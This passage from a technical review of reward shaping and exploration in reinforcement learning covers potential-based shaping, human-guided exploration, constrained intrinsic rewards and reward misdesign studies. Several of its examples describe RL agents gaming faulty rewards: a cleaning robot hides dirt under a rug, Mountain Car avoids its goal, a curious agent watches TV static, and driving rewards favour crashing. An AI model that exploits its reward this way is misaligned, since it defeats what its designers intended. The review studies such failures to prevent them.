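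They use the split to sort added rewards by the kind of value each stands for. Novelty bonuses and information gain stand for the value of information. A reward for approaching a visible goal stands for opportunity, because the agent already knows where the goal is and learns nothing on the way. An added reward misleads the agent when it doesn't match the value it stands for. For example, a novelty bonus can reward the agent for watching television static, which has no value of information because the agent can't use it to earn anything.

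The first of their two guarantees concerns meta-learning, in which an outer program searches for a good learning algorithm. Adding a shaping reward based on any potential over histories leaves the best algorithm unchanged, and the shaping reward must again take this form if the guarantee has to hold for every task. They tested this with two levers, one that gave a reward 90% of the time and one that did so 10% of the time, and allowed ten pulls to find out which was which. Without shaping, the outer program began with algorithms that explored too much. Setting φ to the number of pulls of whichever lever gave the first reward led the program to good algorithms sooner, and it still reached the best one. When they instead added that number directly as a reward, the resulting algorithms stuck with that lever even if it was the bad one.

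The second guarantee concerns ordinary training, where an agent learns a policy for one task over many episodes. It needs stronger conditions because it would make no sense to set the potential to zero at the end of each episode, when what the agent has learned is still valuable. Lidayan and colleagues therefore keep the leftover term γᴺφ(h) and require φ to have an upper limit and never to fall during training. Such a potential must eventually level off. After that, the agent's behaviour can raise it by no more than some tiny ε, and a policy that maximises the combined return is at most ε worse on the task than the best policy. The theorem doesn't give the number of steps before the potential levels off.

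Suppose one lever out of 100 gives a reward of 10, and φ is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Once the agent has tried all of them, φ stays at 100. At γ = 0.9, every pull then adds a shaping reward of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, whichever lever the agent chooses. In the experiment, this shaping led the agent to try more levers than random exploration alone, and it settled on the right one. When the agent instead received a bonus for varying its last ten pulls, it kept switching between the right lever and others.

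The constant penalty is a problem if the agent can avoid some of it by ending an episode early. The theorem assumes that all episodes have the same length. If they don't, the designer has to add the shaping rewards for the missing steps to the final step's reward.

Lidayan and colleagues handled early endings this way in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to climb out and each step costs 1. They compared three ways to use the car's distance from the bottom:

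- **As a direct reward.** The car climbed higher early in training, but it later learned to avoid the goal and go on collecting the reward.
- **As a potential over states.** The best policy stayed the same, but the shaping didn't help the agent learn. The researchers suggest that the charges for rolling back, which the car has to do, may have cancelled the encouragement.
- **As a potential over histories.** They set φ to a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far, which rolling back can't reduce. The agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without shaping.

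The last two rewards have comparable guarantees but very different effects on learning. Choosing between them required knowing that, in this task, the car must first move away from the goal.

They also converted a curiosity bonus. In a world of eight places, with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end, an agent with a strong enough bonus for prediction error learned to watch the television and got almost no reward. The researchers replaced the bonus with two potentials. The first was the error of a fixed model on the current state, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar places but penalizes it for leaving them. The second was the best accuracy so far of the agent's own model on a fixed set of test transitions, which the agent can't keep raising by watching television. The agent then found the reward sooner than with no bonus. The researchers chose both the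 fixed model and the test transitions by hand, which is easy with eight places but harder in a video game.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) preserve the best policy in a different way, by cancelling the bonuses within each episode. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), can use almost any bonus, including one that depends on the agent's history. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts them all. The amount subtracted must also offset the discounting for the bonuses to cancel exactly. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 100 steps, cancelling a bonus of 1 on the first step requires subtracting 1/0.99⁹⁹, or about 2.7, on the last. The amount rises to about 151 for an episode of 500 steps and about 23,000 for one of 1,000.

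Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which had mixed effects in the MiniGrid tests described earlier, lets the designer subtract each bonus sooner. If the subtraction comes ten steps after the bonus, it needs to be only 1.11 times the bonus. But because it follows the bonus so closely, the agent gets little net encouragement to make a long journey to somewhere new.

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), a later method from the same research group, relaxes the requirement that the bonuses cancel. Policies may collect different total bonuses, as long as the difference never makes an action that is worse for the task look better than the best one. This allows more kinds of bonus than any potential function does. But it requires estimating how good each action is for the task, and an agent that has never reached its goal has little basis for that estimate.

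Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling bonuses at the end of an episode because, they argue, the information remains useful. The objection is fair if the bonus is meant to represent the value of what the agent has learned. But cancellation works from the first episode, while their own guarantee holds only once the potential has levelled off.

### What the guarantee covers

All these theorems compare policies by their full return. An agent that considers only the next k steps maximises a partial sum that includes a leftover term, γᵏφ. Lidayan and colleagues show that this can reduce the unshaped return from those steps by up to 2γᵏφmax, where φmax is the largest absolute value of the potential. With φmax = 5 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 3.7 for k = 100 and 0.07 for k = 500.

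The theorems are of little use to an agent that never gets near the best policy, like some in the MiniGrid tests. They also don't show whether the task reward is right. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, combined potential-based shaping with a deliberately faulty task reward. A cleaning robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It is meant to put the dirt in the bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it there, or cover a patch with a rug. The reward is based on a cheap sensor's count of squares that don't look dirty, so a covered patch counts as clean.

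The sensor score doesn't distinguish removing dirt from covering it. Osei wrote two programs and ran both on 20 random layouts. The one that covered every patch averaged a score of 24.0, the highest possible, but delivered no dirt to the bin. The one that carried dirt to the bin averaged a score of 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 patches.

The learning agent's potential was minus the distance to the nearest dirt or, if it was carrying some, minus a distance that led it to the bin and then to the next patch. Osei chose this form so that the shaping would not introduce a fault of its own. The paper doesn't mention setting the potential to zero when an episode ends. Any leftover would be small, though, because discounting at γ = 0.95 reduces it to 13% of its size after 40 steps, and Osei had already scaled the shaping down to a fifth. After 500 episodes, the agent scored 23 on the sensor,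 covered two patches and delivered no dirt.

The shaping left the best policy unchanged, as the theorem implies. It drew the agent towards the dirt, where covering a patch in one action gave as much reward as vacuuming it up. Learning to deliver the dirt instead would not have increased the agent's reward as measured by the sensor.

Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still carrying any at the end. The new agent covered nothing, delivered two patches and again scored 23. The penalty may not be the only cause, because this agent also trained for 800 episodes and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. The result comes from one layout, and Osei reports total gains of 2 for one agent and 3 for the other, which is inconsistent because both start from the same position and finish on 23.

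The penalty can't be potential-based, because correcting a faulty task reward means changing which policy is best, and potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

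## Using guidance to steer exploration without making it the goal

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy unchanged by restricting the form of the added reward. A designer can also use almost any guidance to choose where the agent gathers experience, as long as the final policy doesn't learn to pursue that guidance. Go-Explore, for example, uses novelty to direct its search but never as a reward. Some other methods direct the search with human judgements, and others allow an exploration bonus only while it doesn't reduce the agent's task reward.

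### Asking people which state is closer

Torne and colleagues' method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), is for tasks that consist of reaching a goal state, such as a kitchen with the microwave open. The agent learns its policy without any hand-written reward. HuGE repeats four steps:

1. People see pictures of two states that the agent has reached and click on the one closer to the goal. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, training continues without them.
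2. A neural network learns from the clicks to estimate f, the distance from a state to the goal.
3. The agent picks a state it has reached before, favouring those with a low f, uses its current policy to go back there, and then takes random actions.
4. The policy trains on the agent's attempts, treating the states it actually reached as the goals (hindsight relabelling).

The network assumes that a person comparing states 1 and 2 picks state 1 with probability

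p = e^(−f₁)/(e^(−f₁) + e^(−f₂))

The agent then returns to each state with a probability proportional to e^(−αf), where α determines how much it trusts the estimates. It follows that the agent returns to state 1 more often than to state 2 by a factor of

(p/(1 − p))^α

If three people in four think state 1 is closer, the agent returns to it 3 times as often as to the other state at α = 1, and 243 times as often at α = 5. At α = 0, the clicks have no effect, and the agent returns equally often to every state it has reached.

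The policy learns by imitating the agent's own actions, regardless of what people click. A mistaken click can make the robot spend too long at a cabinet, but it can't teach the robot to mistake an open cabinet for an open microwave. The learned routes may include detours because some of the imitated actions were random.

HuGE would not suit a task such as walking at a steady speed with little effort, because success depends on how the agent behaves throughout and can't be judged from its final state.

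### The same formula as a reward and as a guide

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks. Two involved navigating through rooms or a maze. The other four used a robot arm to push a puck around walls, open three parts of a kitchen in order, stack three blocks, or build a small castle from four pieces. In these tests, a program made the comparisons instead of people, using a simple formula for progress based on the remaining distances and, in the longer tasks, on which stages were complete.

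The researchers also trained a PPO agent with that formula as a dense reward. The table shows the distance from the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | HuGE | PPO, dense reward | PPO, sparse reward | Reward learned from comparisons | Relabelling without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
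| Maze | 0.8 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| Puck and walls | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 2.84 | 7.63 | 3.43 | 11.72 |
| Three blocks | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Castle | 0.36 | 12.75 | 12.75 | 12.54 | 12.87 |

The dense reward was enough for both navigation tasks, but it did no better than the sparse reward on the blocks and castle tasks. On those tasks, HuGE reached the goal or came close when it used the same formula to choose where to explore next. A formula can therefore be good enough to guide exploration but still work poorly as a reward to maximise.

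This does not show that HuGE beats a good dense reward. Torne and colleagues deliberately did no reward engineering, so their PPO agent's reward represents a designer's first attempt. The dense rewards designed for ManiSkill, by contrast, worked well on tabletop tasks.

HuGE also differs from PPO in that it returns to promising states before exploring, not just in how it uses the formula. The fairest test of the guidance itself is a version of HuGE that returns to rarely visited states instead. The researchers ran that version only in the four rooms, where it ended 0.13 from the goal on average and did clearly worse than HuGE. On the five other tasks, nobody can separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of returning before exploring.

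### Annotators and robots

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues also collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries. The volunteers were acquaintances of the team's collaborators and needed no expertise. Each spent about two minutes on the task, for a total of less than four hours. The agent learned better from their answers than from the program's, perhaps because people noticed kinds of progress that the formula missed. It also did better than an agent trained on 1,670 comparisons from four people, but the larger group supplied 60% more answers, so the result doesn't show that variety helped.

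Two trials used a real robot arm that learned from camera images. In one, the robot learned to pick up socks and put them in place, with about 130 comparisons and 20 to 30 hours of training (the paper gives both figures). In the other, it learned to draw the letter U in six hours, with 150 comparisons. One person made the comparisons in each trial. Both policies began by imitating five imperfect demonstrations. The researchers expected training to take too long without them.

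The drawing task shows why someone might want to avoid writing a reward. A formula for how closely a half-finished drawing resembles a U would be tedious to write, but a person can compare two drawings at a glance.

More frequent comparisons reduce the number of attempts the agent needs but increase total human work. In the four rooms, five comparisons at a time worked about as well as 20 or 100, while one at a time worked much worse. A designer can therefore ask people for comparisons rarely if the simulator is fast, but may prefer to ask often when training a slow robot.

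### A bonus that must not cost task reward

HuGE has no use for a score, so it can't learn a game in which the aim is to collect as many points as possible. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, keep both the task reward and an exploration bonus, but limit what the bonus can do. Write J_task(π) for a policy's return from the task reward alone and J_mix(π) for its return from the task reward plus the weighted bonus. An ordinary agent with a bonus maximises J_mix. Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) maximises it subject to the constraint

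J_task(π) = the highest possible J_task

Under this constraint, the bonus could only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task.

Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy to maximise the task reward and uses its return as a substitute. The first policy, π_mix, then maximises

J_mix(π_mix) + μ[J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task)]

The multiplier μ is the price of losing task reward. It starts at 0.5 and changes whenever EIPO finishes a round of training for π_mix:

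μ ← μ − 0.005 × [J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task)]

If π_mix earns 4 less than π_task, μ rises by 0.02 and the bonus gets slightly less weight. If π_mix earns more, μ falls and the agent explores more.

The two policies take turns gathering experience, and both learn from all of it. When the curious policy finds a reward, the task policy can learn how to get it. This works only if the policies stay fairly similar, because one policy's experience is a poor guide to how a very different policy would perform.

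Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small grid world with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where objects changed position in every episode. An agent with an ordinary random network distillation bonus kept visiting the corridor, and an agent with no bonus sometimes missed the reward. EIPO did better than both. It lowered μ until the agent began to find the reward, then raised μ.

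They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each. Averaged over the games, a PPO agent with the ordinary bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring one without it, while EIPO had a 65% chance. The table shows average scores on six of the games. "Scaled reward" means the researchers adjusted the size of the task reward before adding the bonus, as they did in the last three columns.

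| Game | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Bonus, scaled reward | Faded bonus | Separate policies | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 0 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 14,996 | 15,352 |
| Yars' Revenge | 92,556 | 73,411 | 85,852 | 77,850 | 124,984 | 149,710 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 9,965 | 4,929 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
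| Private Eye | 98 | 86 | 115 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Chen and colleagues present Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond as contrasting cases. The ordinary bonus was essential in the first and harmful in the second, while EIPO did well in both. (PPO without a bonus did better on Montezuma's Revenge in Burda and colleagues' experiments, with about 20 times as much training.)

The contrast is weaker evidence for EIPO than it looks, because scaling the task reward also solved the problem. With that change alone, the bonus agent scored 13,474 on James Bond and slightly more than EIPO on Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers varied λ, James Bond agents scored higher with a fairly large bonus than with a very small one, so too much curiosity doesn't fully explain the original failure.

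The results across all the games are better evidence. EIPO had a better than even chance of beating each alternative in the table, and it outscored the ordinary bonus on a selection of games where the researchers tuned λ separately for each game. But EIPO mostly prevents losses, and doesn't seem to increase the benefit of a bonus that already helps. In the 30 games where the ordinary bonus beat PPO, its median score was 1.22 times PPO's, and EIPO's was 1.13 times.

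EIPO also can't switch a bad bonus off completely, because μ only raises the weight of the task reward. Chen and colleagues saw this limit when they replaced random network distillation with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus. In the game Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, and the agent got a large bonus for failing to predict them. EIPO reduced the damage from this bonus but still scored lower than PPO without a bonus.

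### Separating, fading and learning the guidance

Action Guidance, which Huang and Ontañón proposed in 2020 for real-time strategy games, trains a main policy only on the sparse task reward and helper policies on shaped rewards. The helpers choose many of the actions early in training and fewer later, and the main policy learns from the experience they produce. The shaped rewards can favor suboptimal behavior, as long as the helpers sometimes reach states where the main policy can find the task reward.

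The separate-policy version in the Atari table keeps the exploring policy close to the task policy but has no constraint like EIPO's. It did well on Yars' Revenge but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, probably because a policy explores poorly when it stays close to one that has learned nothing.

A designer can also fade out the bonus during training, so that the agent eventually learns from the task reward alone. This requires only a schedule, and it made random network distillation more reliable across the Atari games. But EIPO beat the faded bonus 59% of the time. One reason is that the need for exploration doesn't always decline during training. EIPO's multiplier μ rose in most games, consistent with a fading schedule, but it fell in some, including Carnival, where the score jumped near the end as the agent began to explore more.

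*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used four evolutionary algorithms to search for schedules that change the weights of three added rewards, given for having any effect on the world, for novelty and for being near the goal. The algorithms tried up to 12 schedules in each of 15 generations, training a new agent for every schedule and scoring it on the task reward. On a small DoorKey map, all four found schedules that improved on the task reward alone, with average returns of 0.67 to 0.74 compared with 0.67.

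On a KeyCorridor map, the best schedule scored 0.90 against 0.87 for the task reward alone, but two of the four algorithms found schedules that scored only 0.27. Agents trained with those two schedules earned no task reward in seven of ten runs. The search scored schedules on the task reward, but it tested each one with a single random seed, so it could easily select one that worked only by luck.

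Another option is to learn the shaping reward itself. In *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla present ExploRS, which adds a count bonus and a learned reward to the task reward. The agent maximises all three together, so ExploRS, unlike HuGE, doesn't separate guidance from the objective. But it ties the learned reward to the task by adjusting it to favour actions that led to more task reward than usual.

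A theorem about a simplified learner shows that the two terms need each other. The learner starts in a chain with n₁ places on the right, where the reward is, and n₂ places on the left. The last column gives the number of steps for n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

| Added reward | Steps to learn the best policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | 524,288 |
| Learned term only | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | 524,288 |
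| Count bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | 62 |

The learned term is useless before the first success, because it has nothing to learn from. After that, it can propagate information about the reward along the chain much faster than ordinary learning would.

Learned shaping can also reinforce a mistake. Devidze and colleagues built a task in which an agent earns 1 for picking the right key from ten and taking it to the goal, and 0.01 for reaching the goal without it. Three methods that learned a shaping reward without an exploration bonus did worse than no shaping. Their agents found the small reward first, and the learned shaping encouraged them to keep collecting it. ExploRS did best because its bonus gave the agent a reason to try other keys.

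The most detailed control gives each state its own bonus weight. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose a weight between 0.1 and 2 for each state, on top of a fixed overall scale. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward the agent later collects. For example, if surprises near a locked door tend to come before success and surprises in an empty corner don't, the network raises the bonus at the door and lowers it in the corner.

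They tested this on five MiniGrid maps with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus. On four of them, the adaptive weights generally matched or beat five fixed weights and varied less between runs. By the end of training on DoorKey and RedBlueDoors, most weights had fallen close to the minimum. On the fifth map, a large empty room, the method had no clear advantage because almost every attempt earned zero reward, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with.

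Correlation with high returns is also an imperfect guide to where to explore. States that come before high returns are often ones the agent already handles well, and a corridor it has never followed to the end has no returns to correlate with.

### When bad guidance hides the solution

Torne and colleagues claim that wrong or missing feedback hampers exploration but that the policy still converges to the best one. Their tests in the four rooms support this for random errors. They added errors with a typical size of 1 to the distances that the program compared, although the route from start to goal was 1.6 long. Three places then seemed closest to the goal. The agent explored around all three and learned to reach each one, and so learned to reach the real goal. An agent that maximised the estimates as a reward might have settled at one of the wrong places. HuGE also succeeded, but more slowly,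 when the researchers stopped updating the estimates partway through the rooms.

Random errors are easier to handle than a mistake someone makes every time, because random errors partly cancel out. In the four rooms, the agent starts in the room next to the goal's, but a wall separates them and the route leads through the other two rooms. The program measured distance along that route. Someone who judged by straight-line distance would keep sending the agent back to the wall.

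Suppose the agent in the 20-place corridor receives a hint at each place and follows it 90% of the time, and 30% of the hints are wrong. If the errors are new on every attempt, the agent chooses correctly 66% of the time at each place, and about one attempt in 4,000 succeeds. If the same six hints are wrong every time, the chance of success is 0.9¹⁴ × 0.1⁶, or about 1 in 4.4 million. That is about four times worse than ignoring the hints, which would succeed once in about a million attempts.

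HuGE gives every state the agent has reached some chance of selection. But if 99% of people wrongly prefer the wall, the agent returns there 99 times as often as to the doorway at α = 1, and about 9.5 billion times as often at α = 5. With enough time it would explore from the doorway, but training could end long before then. Relabelling can't make up for this, because the agent has no examples of reaching a place it has never been.

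Methods that use the task reward to correct their guidance cannot do so before the first success. If neither of EIPO's policies has found any task reward, both earn zero, so the constraint holds and μ doesn't change. An agent watching static on a television could satisfy the constraint indefinitely. On Private Eye, all the agents in the Atari table scored about 100, and adjusting the weight of an unhelpful bonus made no difference.

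A simple precaution is to ignore the guidance on half of all attempts. In the corridor, bad hints would then, at most, roughly double the time that unguided exploration takes. This helps little where unguided exploration is hopeless, as in the 40-place corridor.

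## Comparing the approaches on the same tasks, and what each costs the designer

A few researchers have trained agents on the same task with a dense reward and with a sparse one, with mixed results. Dense rewards had the clearest advantage in Lee and colleagues' ManiSkill experiment, where using one raised the success rate from 17% to 74% with the same algorithm and amount of training. Sparse rewards did better in other experiments, but most of those used a much simpler dense reward or changed something else at the same time.

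### Simple distance rewards for moving a box

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, a simulated robot arm had to push a box across a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The sparse reward was −1 for every step on which the object was too far from its target and 0 otherwise. The standard algorithm DDPG solved none of the three tasks without hindsight relabelling, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it.

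The researchers then replaced the sparse reward with

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where g is the target and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after an action. (This λ is not a bonus coefficient.) With λ = 0 the formula penalises distance, and with λ = 1 it rewards progress. They tried several versions, and the arm failed all three tasks with every one of them, with or without relabelling. Limiting the penalty for large distances didn't help, and neither did an extra term for moving the gripper towards the object.

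They suggest two reasons. The formula depends on the exact distance at every step, while success depends only on whether the object ends up close enough. The formula also penalises clumsy attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. For example, the best version they tried sets the reward to minus the squared distance. If the box is 20 cm from its target and an unskilled push moves it 5 cm, equally often straight towards the target and straight away from it, the squared distance becomes 225 or 625. That averages 425, compared with 400 if the arm leaves the box alone, so pushing lowers the reward on average until the arm learns to aim. With the sparse reward, both pushes leave the box too far from the target and earn −1, the same as doing nothing.

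This result is stronger evidence against simple distance formulas than against dense rewards in general. The researchers note that earlier successes on difficult manipulation tasks usually relied on more complicated rewards, such as Popov and colleagues' five-term reward for stacking bricks. They add that writing such a reward takes a lot of knowledge about the task, and in some cases may not be much easier than programming the robot's behaviour directly.

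### Learning quickly or finishing quickly

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards for Reacher, a task where a simulated two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target quickly and stay there. They ran the learning algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) 30 times with each reward, using the same settings.

| | Dense reward | Contact reward | Time penalty |
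|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | 1 on the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | 1 on the target, otherwise 0 | −1 |
| End of the episode | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000 steps | When the fingertip has almost stopped on the target |
| Learning | Fastest | Somewhat slower | Slowest and most variable |

The agents trained with the time penalty learned most slowly but ended up with the best policies. They reached the target about three times as fast as the others on an easy version of the task and about twice as fast on a hard one, and they stayed on it longer. On the hard version, they even collected more of the dense reward than the agents trained to maximise it. The agents trained on the dense reward therefore did worse there because they hadn't found the better behaviour, not because of reward hacking.

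Sparseness alone doesn't explain the advantage either. The contact reward is also sparse, and agents trained with it did about as well as those trained with the dense reward, or slightly better, even when Vasan and colleagues judged both by contact. The time penalty came with a different rule for ending the episode. Only agents trained with the time penalty had to bring the fingertip almost to a stop on the target, which is useful practice for staying there, and the other agents struggled to do it.

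The advantage was also much smaller outside the simulator. On two real robot arms that learned from camera images, policies trained with the time penalty were only slightly faster than those trained with a dense reward.

Vasan and colleagues also offer a test to predict whether a sparse reward will work. Before training, the designer runs the robot with random actions for 20,000 steps and counts how often it reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues consider about 10 successes enough. The 10-place version of the corridor described at the start would just pass this test, since random choices reach the end about once in 2,000 steps. In the 20-place corridor, successes are about a thousand times too rare.

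How often a robot reaches its goal depends partly on how long each attempt lasts. One of the real arms reached its goal about 13 times in 20,000 steps with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds per attempt, but only 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. A longer attempt gives the robot more time to find the goal but also more time to get stuck. Each test took between 13 and 33 minutes on the real robots, so a designer can try a few limits before deciding to write a dense reward.

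### One goal and no reward

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent no reward, only one example of the finished state, such as a block lying in the correct bin. The agent learns two neural networks, one that turns the current state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another that turns a possible later state into a list ψ(s_f). Each training example combines a state and action from the agent's experience with a state that followed some steps later and several unrelated states. Training adjusts the networks so that the product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s_f) is larger for the state that followed than for the unrelated ones.

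This product estimates the logarithm of how many times more common the later state is after that action than in the agent's experience overall. A value of 0.69, or log 2, means twice as common. The policy learns to choose actions with a high value for whatever goal it receives. When the agent gathers experience, it always aims for the one final goal.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a spiral maze and three tasks for a simulated arm: moving a block between bins, putting a lid on a box and inserting a peg. Random actions never completed any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes. On average, their agent first succeeded after 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. SAC rarely reached the goal on any of the four tasks, even with dense rewards. For the arm tasks, the dense rewards were the hand-written ones in Meta-World, the benchmark the tasks came from.

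Neither result shows that removing the dense reward helped, because the learning algorithm changed as well. SAC with a sparse reward also failed, with or without hindsight relabelling. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, the method was no longer effective. They say they don't understand why the method explores so well.

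Liu and colleagues' comparison with easier practice goals is cleaner because it used the same algorithm. Agents that pursued a random mix of easy, medium and hard goals while gathering experience did clearly worse than agents that always pursued the hard one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* seems to show the opposite, since its agents learned faster when their goals varied. But Liu and colleagues' policy also trained on many goals when it learned from stored experience, and it did worse when they restricted that training to the final goal. Training on many goals may therefore help even if the agent doesn't deliberately pursue them. Because the mix was random, the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a curriculum that moves from easy goals to hard ones.

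One advantage of leaving the method open was that different runs found different solutions. In one run, the arm slid the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. In another, it picked the block up and dropped it gently. A dense reward with a term for grasping would have favoured the second solution, although both put the block in the correct bin.

### What makes the comparisons unfair

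The amount of work behind the dense reward varies widely. ManiSkill's rewards came from the benchmark's designers, while the box-pushing experiment used short distance formulas and Torne and colleagues deliberately used a first attempt. The effort spent tuning exploration bonuses varies too. *Hindsight Experience Replay* tried 11 coefficients for its count bonus with each of four ways of dividing up the space, and reported the best of the 44 combinations. Even then, the agent made some progress only on the sliding task. A bonus tuned this way on every task has an advantage over one that keeps the same coefficient throughout.

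Which approach does better can also depend on the length of training. In Vasan and colleagues' simulations, the dense reward would have come out ahead if training had stopped early. Its faster learning matters more when experience is hard to collect. The 50 million steps in the ManiSkill comparison would take 23 days of continuous movement on a real arm that acts 25 times a second. At the same rate, and with about 125 steps per attempt, Liu and colleagues' agent would have needed about 22 hours to insert the peg for the first time. This time is easy to overlook when a simulator runs many copies of the task at once.

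The comparison also depends on which score is used. Liu and colleagues found that SAC's dense reward rose throughout training although the agent rarely reached the goal, so the reward alone would have made training look successful. Devidze compares designed rewards on small navigation tasks and avoids this problem by scoring every agent on the original task reward, whichever reward it learned from. Reporting the dense reward as well is useful because it can show whether an agent failed to maximise its reward or maximised the wrong one.

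Most of these experiments also test agents only on the task they trained for. *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020) instead describes an experiment in which children aged four to six explored a virtual maze, either with rewards along the route to a goal or with only the goal. The researchers then blocked the best route, expecting children who had followed the rewards to take longer to find another. Early data suggested that these children explored less but coped just as well with the blocked route. The researchers were still collecting data and gave no figures for this experiment.

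### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works well with one algorithm also works with another. On their hunger-and-thirst grid, a reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger.

Changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking of the rewards. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A reward that beat another at 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of also beating it at 0.8.

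They then compared four learning algorithms using 107 expert-written rewards. With one of these rewards, agents trained with DDQN spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while agents trained with A2C averaged 107 such steps. When they repeated the comparison with 30 runs of each, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant. For both A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the task reward.

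The experts had written these rewards in one-hour sessions. Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American universities, mostly doctoral students, and paid them $40 each, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The participants could choose the algorithm and its settings as well as the reward. Every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone, but 97% of participants added something to it. On average they tried about four rewards.

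The faulty rewards that 53% of participants wrote often worked only for some layouts of the grid. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the final rewards led to the intended best policy, compared with 47% when the two were as far apart as possible.

One participant's reward shows why distance matters. It gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1 for being both. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent gets there before it becomes thirsty, eats ten times and walks back thirsty and hungry. The trip earns

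9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

over 28 steps. Staying at the water and drinking can earn up to 8.4 in the same time, so the agent does better by never eating. If the food were only three steps away, the same trip would earn 7.9 over 16 steps, compared with at most 4.8 for drinking.

The participant had ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, as 83% of the experts did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

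They also looked for rewards that participants had fitted too closely to their own algorithm and settings. They found this in 15 (68%) of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and finished with one that worked in at least the easiest layout. A participant was counted if one of their earlier rewards clearly beat their final one with any of three standard algorithms. "Clearly" meant at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per 200-step episode. The test doesn't require the final reward to have worked better in the participant's own set-up, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen the worse reward.

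But some of the differences were far above the threshold. One participant switched from a reward that gave DDQN 138,092 steps without hunger to one that gave it 1,031. The second reward used values up to 100 instead of 1, which may have been enough to disrupt learning.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Published rewards have similar faults, even when their designers had much more than an hour to design them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars, mostly in simulation. At least 13 used reward shaping, such as rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Of the ten papers reviewed in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved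 the best policy.

For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could compare the return for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the return for one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

Suppose, for example, that a car earns 10 for each kilometre and nothing for staying parked. If it crashes halfway through a 1 km trip, it has already earned 5, so any crash penalty below 5 makes crashing better than staying parked. With a penalty of 100, each crash leaves the car with a net reward of −95, and it breaks even if it completes 9.5 trips for every crash, or 10 km of driving per crash. The break-even distance equals the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, so raising it to a million kilometres would require a penalty of 10 million.

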